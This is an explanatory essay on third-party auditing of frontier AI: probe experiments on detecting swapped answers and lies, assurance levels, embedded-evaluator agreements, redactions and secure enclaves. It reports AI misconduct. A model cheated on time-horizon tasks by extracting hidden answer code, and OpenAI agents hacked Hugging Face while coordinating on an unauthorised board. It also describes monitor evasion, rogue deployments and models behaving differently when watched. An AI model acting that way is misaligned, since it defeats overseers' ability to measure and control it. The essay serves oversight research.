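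The company can do most of the work of running the model and grading its answers, even if the auditor doesn't trust it. In the simplest version, the auditor draws the samples, the company reports a result for each, and the auditor rechecks a random few herself. To shift an average of yes-or-no results by one percentage point, the company would have to falsify at least 1% of them. If she rechecks 300 at random, she will miss every false one only about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Her share of the work falls to the order of 1/g, which saves a lot of expert time if the answers need an expert to grade them. The method assumes that the model stays the same throughout. It also works less well when grading is a matter of judgement, because the version that allows for disagreement between the two parties' graders requires a margin of more than twice their average disagreement.

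Outputs can be enough for harder questions too, at least when the model is small. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026), GPT-6 Astra audited 32 models that predict stroke patients' outcomes from 25 facts about each patient. The researchers had planted a flaw in 24 of the models, such as reversing the effect of a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra could see only the models' predictions, but found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. For two neural networks without planted flaws, the researchers also gave it the weights. This barely improved its description of what the networks compute, which accounted for 95.1% of the variation in their output with the weights and 94.7% without.

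GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of its reports, and 60% failed, mostly because the irregularity was real but smaller than the threshold Liu and Yang had set in advance. Someone would have to sort through all of these reports. The result is weak evidence about language models, because an auditor can explore a model with 25 inputs by changing them one or two at a time, which would not work for a model that accepts any text.

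More queries reduce random error but not systematic error. If the auditor's test applications differ from real ones, 5,000 of them will give a very precise estimate of the wrong gap. The estimate could also be wrong if the model treats the auditor differently from other users. The journalist Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found frontier models somewhat more cautious when they appeared to be talking to employees of AI companies, though the effects were small on average.

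An approval-rate gap doesn't measure everything people mean by fairness, as the steering audit in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* illustrates. Making many queries doesn't help if they are all of the wrong kind. The black-box techniques in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* failed even when the auditors knew what condition activated the hidden loyalty.

### Catching a swapped answer

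In Goyal and colleagues' second task, the developer cheats by returning the model's response to a different application from the one the auditor submitted. The researchers trained 1,500 more small classifiers and chose substitutes that would be hard to spot. Each substitute resembled the real application but received the opposite decision, with about the same confidence.

A probe that received only the decisions did no better than guessing, regardless of its size or how many queries it had. Its AUROC was about 0.50. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen manipulated response above a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. An "approve" on its own looks the same whichever application produced it, unless the auditor already knows how this particular model decides.

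Access to the raw score behind the decision raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and access to the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first hidden layer added 0.05, plausibly because it retains details of the input that later layers lose. With all of this access, the average AUROC was about 0.69, which is still poor, although that average includes probes trained on only one query per model. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

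The access an auditor needed also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. In a variation, the researchers simply swapped in the most similar application that had received the opposite decision. Such applications tend to be borderline cases with raw scores close to zero, so an auditor could detect the swap almost perfectly from the raw score alone. However, the cheating developer in these tests always handed over genuine activations, though for the wrong application. A developer who also fabricated activations might be harder to catch. Goyal and colleagues expect fabricating activations to be more difficult than flipping an answer, but their experiment doesn't include it.

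### Detecting lies

The third task used four open-weight language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a simple statement was true, and a system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. In one example, Llama was told to deceive and said that Bishkek was a kind of Kyrgyz cuisine, not a city. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the system prompt, and had to classify whether the reply was a lie.

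The table gives the average AUROC over the four models for the largest probes. Each row includes the access in the rows above it.

| What the probe received | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the question and reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Summary of the reply's token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer, near the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

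Nearly all the gain from internal access came with the first hidden layer the probe received. That layer added 0.13 on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. A probe given this layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Larger probes hardly helped. Logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs to a probability, did about as well as the neural networks.

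The averages hide differences between models. Among smaller probes with 3,000 transcripts, text alone gave an AUROC of 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model where extra data could make up for the missing hidden layers, and where deeper layers kept helping. A regulator who set an access requirement after testing one model could easily require too much or too little access for another.

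The comparison also understates what auditors can do with only the text. The probe received each reply as a compressed count of its words and had no knowledge of the world. These lies were false answers to simple factual questions, so an auditor who looked up the facts should catch most of them without any internal access. The training data was also repetitive, because each model had only about 300 statements and the largest sets mostly added more transcripts about the same ones. An auditor with 3,000 varied examples might have done better.

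Real auditors don't know in advance how a model will lie, so Goyal and colleagues tested their already-trained probes on three other kinds of lie. In the first, the model denies knowing an answer after the user states a harmful purpose. In the second, the user also states a harmful purpose, and the model picks a different answer to a multiple-choice question from the one it normally gives. In the third, the model describes its character as the opposite of what it usually claims.

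With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones. On the multiple-choice lies it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, which is no better than guessing. The best result on the new lies was 0.87, for Qwen's denials of knowledge.

The probes had probably learned features specific to the lies they were trained on. The model told all of those lies just after processing an instruction to deceive, so the probes may have been detecting the instruction as much as the lie. Llama's results fit this explanation. Its probes' scores fell least, to 0.81, on lies about the model's own character, where the system prompt can also tell the model to lie. The system prompts in the other two settings contain no such instruction.

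If that is right, extra access and data can make a probe worse at catching unfamiliar lies by letting it fit the familiar ones more closely. On the multiple-choice lies, Llama's probes scored 0.57 with token probabilities and 0.49 with all the hidden layers. For probes with hidden layers, increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 lowered the AUROC on new kinds of lie by 0.015 to 0.028 on average, though it helped for some combinations of model and lie. An auditor who tested her probe only on familiar lies would see a nearly perfect score and no sign that it did worse on unfamiliar ones.

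### Limits of the experiments

The classifiers in the first two tasks had five inputs and 865 parameters. The largest probes were more than a hundred times bigger than the models they audited, whereas an auditor's probe would be much smaller than a leading language model. The third task used models of realistic size, but it covered only one audit question and took its lies from a benchmark.

Goyal and colleagues also describe their scores as lower bounds, because a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources. Better probes could also change the comparison between levels of access. A probe that reads text better would reduce the apparent value of the hidden layer, and one that reads activations better would increase it.

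These experiments allowed only observation of the model, not fine-tuning, steering, computing gradients or choosing each query based on the last answer. Fine-tuning was the most effective method in the sandbagging contest, but a scale that runs from the output to the first hidden layer does not include it. The diminishing returns therefore apply to seeing more of a model's activations and may not apply to changing its parameters.

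### The AI Assurance Levels

Policy proposals usually rank levels of access on a single scale. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits of AI companies by how confident the auditor can be in the conclusions. Higher levels require more access, more time and more information about the company.

| Level | Time | Access to models and systems | Confidence the level is meant to give | What could still go wrong |
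|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with reasoning, logits and control over filters | No glaring problems in what the auditor examined | Any deliberate concealment, or abilities that need sophisticated methods to bring out |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, with all safeguards removable and samples of logs | Direct evidence supports the company's claims in the areas sampled, and the audited model is the one in use | Sophisticated fraud, or training runs the company has not disclosed |
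| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, with training data and continuous monitoring | The conclusion is very likely true, and most concealment would come to light | Compromised monitoring or hardware, or collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Inspection of weights and deployment settings, tamper-evident logs and hardware checks | The conclusion holds even against a well-funded effort to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

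Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. Their cost estimates, which they called very uncertain, were $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

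The levels draw on auditing in other industries and on arms control rather than on experiments with AI models. At higher levels, the auditor trusts the company less. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, while an AAL-4 auditor assumes that it may be trying hard to deceive her. The manipulation task gives some support for linking lower trust to greater access. An auditor who saw only decisions could not detect a developer who swapped answers, but access to internals gave her at least a weak way to do so.

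A single ladder of access levels fits the other two tasks less well. If the company answers honestly, an auditor with 5,000 queries per group and no access to internals can measure an approval-rate gap far more precisely than one who has the whole model but only 50 queries per group. Giving the first auditor white-box access would burden the company considerably and barely improve her estimate. In lie detection, access to one hidden layer, which is grey-box access (AAL-2), gave almost all the benefit. White-box access (AAL-3) would have added about 0.01, and on some unfamiliar lies more access made the results worse.

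Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should set access, data and computing power together for each audit objective. That seems right, and it doesn't require discarding the AALs. Brundage and colleagues also want access to depend on the particular audit, and their levels apply to whole companies, whereas the experiments concern one measurement on one model at a time. An auditor could study every activation of a company's best-known model and never learn that the company uses a riskier one internally. It would be a mistake to treat the levels as a scale of how well an auditor can answer any given question.

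Auditors need access to people as well as to models. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that this is their primary need, and that a million documents get them no further than none. Even AAL-1 includes interviews with key staff. Chiodo also wants the audit team to have a counterpart for every role on the development team, because he thinks a role without one can't be audited.

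## What access do outside auditors get in practice?

Companies decide what outside auditors may see, usually in a separate agreement for each audit. Auditors were used to testing a nearly finished model through a programming interface, but during 2026 these agreements began to let them read confidential documents, question employees and work in the companies' offices. Auditors could still rarely examine activations or parameters, and the companies kept some control over what auditors could publish.

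Companies have also promised auditors more access than they have granted. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". The terms that followed in November were much narrower, according to safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Testing before release

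The most established arrangement is a test shortly before a model's release. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. In 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that it worked with the US and UK government institutes and with private evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

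METR (2026) gave an unusually full account of the terms of its access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, and let METR read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also answered questions about risk and told METR about incidents inside the company. METR did not list activations or gradients among the things it received.

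METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task (by the time a skilled person would need) at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated so often that METR considered none of its estimates robust. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400) if it discarded those attempts. METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, partly because of benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

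OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's text. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

This kind of test also has problems that better publication terms would not fix. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and that a misaligned model could do harm during that time, for instance by tampering with its successor. The danger also depends on procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use. METR found it reassuring that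 OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving, but worried that a later model with a cleaner record might just have learned to evade the monitors. METR said that a traditional test before release could not rule this out.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

An auditor can learn more about those procedures from a company's internal documents. In early 2026 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) found that the report mostly presented its evidence clearly. METR was much more critical of another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, and confidential access evidently did not stop it from saying so publicly. In May METR (2026) wrote that this report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey about model use that provided little evidence about overall risk.

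METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* extended this approach to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning, and gave it confidential information about what the models could do and how the company used and monitored them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code) could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any person's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments at the time, but could not have made them very robust against countermeasures.

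METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its confidential facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which no company had the right to veto. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

In the public report, METR lists weaknesses in this process. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, so a reader can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. Companies could also redact or anonymise what they had shared, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions.

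METR relies on good relations with the companies, and it admits that this affected its judgement. It contested relatively few kinds of redaction and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. That may have been necessary to get all four to take part, but a customer or regulator would presumably like to know which had the weakest monitoring.

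### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised shared message board. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate on its premises: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They spent a total of six days there, and METR took no payment from OpenAI.

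In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators wanted to form their own understanding of how the agents had behaved, mostly between July 7 and July 13. The narrow scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's internal investigation and plans for preventing a repeat.

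These exclusions limited the investigation more than the short visit did. The investigators could study what the agents did that week, but assessing how well OpenAI had responded was not part of their job. Apollo Research argues that the problem arose much earlier in development than the final checkpoint, but the earlier incidents from training were also excluded. The hack was also an opportunity to examine METR's reassuring view, from June, of how well OpenAI caught misbehaviour, but the investigators could do so only in part because OpenAI's own investigation was excluded.

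Even so, the arrangement had one clear advantage over a test before release, because the investigators were studying real events. They also published by the end of August, about seven weeks after those events, which is fast for an outside inquiry into a confidential system.

OpenAI could redact the account. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. Readers have to trust METR's judgment of what was important. The assurance also covers only material that the investigators saw, not evidence outside the agreed scope.

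### The September pledges

In September the heads of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outside auditors who work inside a developer's organisation with some of the access its employees have. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the commitments but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

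More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations soon signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. A company should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.
2. Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree.
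3. Evaluators should be able to disclose their methods, findings and terms, and speak directly to the company's board. The company may ask for redactions only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. Companies should not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that survives a dispute.
5. Evaluators should get access equal to that of highly privileged employees, with exceptions for data belonging to customers and other third parties.

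Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic's Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence" days later.

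Both companies feared that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. The negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The fear is reasonable, because an engineer who has spent months reading a company's training records will remember them after leaving. But few organisations do this work. Within one year, METR assessed models or practices at all four companies in its risk report. A ban that applied to whole organisations instead of individuals would make it hard for anyone to gain experience across several companies.

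Staff may also speak less freely to auditors when another employee is in the room. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff.

Evaluators generally accept that companies have secrets to protect. METR called it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for sensitive intellectual property. The dispute is over what should count as secret. A source told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. One example is how fast a company's models are improving. That speed matters to people worried about losing control of AI, and the reasons for it would interest competitors.

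OpenAI's seven principles for safety assessors also included time to fix problems before findings are published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but less so for a finding that the company's safety argument is weak, where it mainly gives the company time to prepare its response.

### What the evaluators got

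Anthropic already had evaluators at work when Amodei made his pledge. METR spent eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. That is nearly 140 person-days, compared with 18 at most for the three investigators at OpenAI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

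METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal performance data, computing power used for training, staff numbers and employee surveys. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI says the access depends on the evaluation and may include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government, and did not mention Altman's earlier promise.

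Apollo's task is to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR's task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities, but only for that run and within the agreed access. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the developer wanted).

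The table compares the arrangements whose duration is public.

| Arrangement | Models | Documents and staff | Team and time | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR with four companies | Most capable internal models, with raw reasoning | Confidential information on abilities, internal use and monitoring | One-month assessment window | Companies could redact their own information or leave silently, but not veto the report |
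| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Behaviour of the agents in one incident | OpenAI's response and earlier training incidents excluded | Three people, six days | OpenAI could redact |
| METR at Anthropic | Data on released and unreleased models, without unrestricted access to the latter | Internal data, a private risk report, about 15 interviews | About 2.5 full-time people, eleven weeks | Anthropic could redact anything non-public |
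| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, some unreleased | Relevant training data, monitoring systems, pre-approved employees | Six people, four months | OpenAI can request redactions, and information from staff needs confirmation |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful, at least one of them internal-only, with raw reasoning | Selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Staff approved by OpenAI, six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

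Goodfire's assignment is the closest to white-box auditing. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will analyse model internals to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. It has the least public role of the evaluators, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The public should not count Goodfire's findings as an independent audit of OpenAI, although none of this makes them wrong.

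Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's evaluators may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

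The restriction on Slack matters because people write differently to colleagues than they do in a document meant for an auditor. An engineer might mention on Slack that a monitor has been down for a week, which an evaluator would not otherwise know to ask about. The messages would also contain much that is unrelated to safety, such as commercial plans and personal matters, so OpenAI has some reason to withhold them. It could still let evaluators search the channels where the relevant teams work.

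Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from misremembered remarks. But if an employee reveals something embarrassing, OpenAI can decline to confirm it, and Apollo then has to find other evidence using access that OpenAI controls. Apollo is still allowed to tell the public that OpenAI declined.

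Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about the scope. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, 2026, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*).

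Outsiders will find it hard to reconcile the two sides' accounts. But Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had described a study of training, evaluations and internal use. Evidence from one part of one model's training was of little use to Apollo in judging whether models misbehave when employees use them.

### When the evidence stays secret

Anthropic let METR see evidence that it withheld from the public. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. It also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for around 80% of the current acceleration. The report begins with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk.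 Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

Readers learned how close Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up from AI was to a doubling, which they could not have found out otherwise. Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

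The public wording was therefore defensible but misleading about how close the company was to its own benchmark. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold. METR thought they plausibly had, though it accepted that catastrophic risk from them in mid-July was low.

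Readers can't check METR's reasoning about the redacted evidence. This matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The published data also support a wide range of estimates. METR's main estimate is that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, but other ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Outside experts can dispute those choices, but they can't assess evidence they haven't seen. A second auditor with the same access could, which is a good reason for the AI Evaluator Forum's demand that companies admit several organisations and let them report their disagreements.

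Auditors have settled on a more modest protection, the right to describe the limits on their work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency". METR may tell the public whether Anthropic used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR's assessment also includes a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to list what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how that affected its conclusions.

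This right gives a company a reason to redact less, because a reader who knows that key evidence is missing can give the conclusion less weight. It also lets readers take an auditor's silence about redactions as a sign that there were none. Without it, an untouched report and a heavily cut one might look the same. The right allowed Apollo to complain about its scope in December instead of waiting until the end of the pilot.

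The right has limits. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. An auditor must also be willing to use the right against a company whose cooperation it needs, and METR's account of its earlier risk report shows how that dependence can make an auditor more lenient.

Transluce's agreement contains a stricter rule, which bars it from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it has access to at least one. If that model deceived people more often than the released ones, Transluce could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full findings and can act on them, but it couldn't tell the public. Yet the internal use of models before release was one of the main reasons for bringing evaluators inside.

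### The case for equal access

The AI Evaluator Forum's fifth condition would replace much of this bargaining with a rule that evaluators should have access to the same relevant systems, data, tools and physical spaces as the company's senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. If those employees need training records to judge whether a model is safe, an evaluator checking their judgement probably needs them too.

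The comparison with employees' access has a practical advantage over a list of permitted documents, because evaluators don't know in advance what exists. During its pilot, Transluce can request more access, but only to things it has heard of, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Employees learn about failed tests and unusual training runs through their work. Von Arx made the same point about interviews, telling NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots".

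Even with the same access as internal evaluators, outside auditors might not see other teams' work, because internal evaluators may not be able to see it either. Some audits also need less access than that. An auditor measuring an approval-rate gap doesn't need the company's Slack messages, though they may be almost all an auditor needs to check whether the company has been frank about an incident.

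The companies' strongest objection is that evaluators want to see the same secrets as employees, who can't publish them, and then write a public report. Some evaluators will also go on to assess a competitor. OpenAI's protocol for its November agreements includes conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which address part of this objection. Confidentiality duties on individual evaluators as strict as those on staff, combined with the Forum's time-limited redactions, would also address part of it. None of these measures requires the company to choose which employees an evaluator may talk to.

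Security is a better reason to limit who can copy a model's parameters than to limit who can see them, because each additional person who can copy them creates another way for them to be stolen. OpenAI already provides Transluce with devices and workspace on its own premises. Secure enclaves, protected hardware that hides the data inside it from the machine's operator, may also let outsiders test a model without receiving a copy. But enclaves can't replace access to internal messages and engineers, which is much of what OpenAI's evaluators lacked in November.

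## Can auditors test a model without taking possession of its weights?

An auditor who has a copy of a model's weights can run any test in private, but the developer can't recall the copy if it leaks. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) attributes the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protection.

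If the developer keeps the weights, the auditor normally has to send test questions to the developer's servers, and the developer can read them. The developer could then train the model on those questions, either deliberately or because old logs ended up in the training data, and a good score would mean little. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. Contracts and promises not to keep logs lower the risk, but the auditor can't check whether the developer honours them. Some questions are also sensitive in themselves, such as those a government uses to test hacking ability.

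In August 2026, two outside evaluators tested a closed Google model in a secure enclave without receiving its weights or showing Google their questions. They saw only the model's answers and still had to trust Google in several respects. An enclave can also let an auditor examine a model's activations, but the published test of this used an open-weight model.

### The security risks of auditor access

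Hurel and colleagues, writing for the defence think tank RUSI, rated the risks of different kinds of access after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The table gives some of their ratings, with a dash where they considered the combination not applicable.

| What the auditor can do | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access left open afterwards |
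|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send queries and read outputs | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Read internals | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Change internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| See training data | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Use the computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

A "high" rating means this kind of access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. It is not an estimate of how likely the harm is. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. Google supported the project.

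They consider the right to change a model's internals the riskiest overall, but auditors need it to bring out hidden abilities by fine-tuning. Much of the danger depends on which copy the auditor changes. If she fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's machines and the developer then deletes it, no customer uses the altered model. The main remaining danger is that someone steals a copy that has lost its safety training.

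The row for reading internals covers both weights and activations, so it is too broad to settle what access an auditor should get. Anyone who can read the weights can copy the model, which usually isn't possible from a few activations. Ordinary queries carry some risk of theft too, since a rival can train its own model on the answers.

Many of the recommended precautions are standard in computer security, such as login credentials that expire, session logs, and checks for accounts left open after an audit. Hurel and colleagues also recommend enclaves to guard against theft and accidental exposure.

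### How a secure enclave works

Cloud companies can encrypt a customer's data while it sits on a disk or travels over a network. But a processor has to work on unencrypted data, and the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI notes that the cloud company can then read the data in memory. An enclave is meant to prevent the company from reading it.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing statements. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. A cloud employee who copied that memory would get only scrambled data.

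The auditor also needs to know what software the enclave is running. As the software loads, each layer computes the next layer's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters that layer. The chip signs the list of hashes, producing a statement called an attestation. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones she expects. She also supplies a random number that must appear in the attestation, so nobody can reuse an old one. The attestation includes a public key that the enclave created when it started, which lets her set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave she has checked.

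A matching hash doesn't show that the software is safe. If the software allows remote logins, for example, an administrator could change the code after the chip has signed the statement. Somebody therefore has to read the source code, build the program from it, and confirm that the result has the same hash. Without that last step, the auditor knows that the enclave is running a particular program but doesn't know what it does.

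Even then she has to trust the chip's manufacturer, because the lowest-level software is closed. Trask and colleagues say that breaking the guarantees would require the cloud provider and the manufacturer to collude, but this doesn't account for hardware flaws. *Attestable Audits* (2025) lists several known types of attack on enclaves, including side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as how long a computation takes. Attestation also helps with known flaws, because a user can refuse to send data to a version that has one.

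### The Gemini evaluation

An ordinary enclave protects one customer from the cloud company, but one used for an audit has to protect two parties from each other. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that compares two numbers, outputs which is larger and deletes both. Each checks the attestation to confirm that the enclave is running that program, then sends in their balance.

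Google DeepMind applied this to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an auditing organisation led by Miles Brundage. The non-profit OpenMined provided PySyft, the software that handled submissions and approvals. The procedure had six steps:

1. Google supplied the weights and the code for running the model. MLCommons, which maintains AI benchmarks, supplied prompts that no model had ever processed, from the reserve set of its AILuminate safety benchmark. They covered hazards such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm.
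2. The parties used an enclave on Google's cloud, with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 chip. Whoever starts the enclave can turn it off but gets no other special privileges.
3. Each side requested the attestation, to check what software the enclave was running.
4. AVERI encrypted the prompts, and both the prompts and the weights entered the enclave through encrypted connections.
5. Each side reviewed the other's code, which could have secret passages blacked out. The enclave would run nothing until both had approved.
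6. The model answered the prompts inside the enclave. AVERI decrypted the answers, and its staff graded them.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute then evaluated the same model using its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

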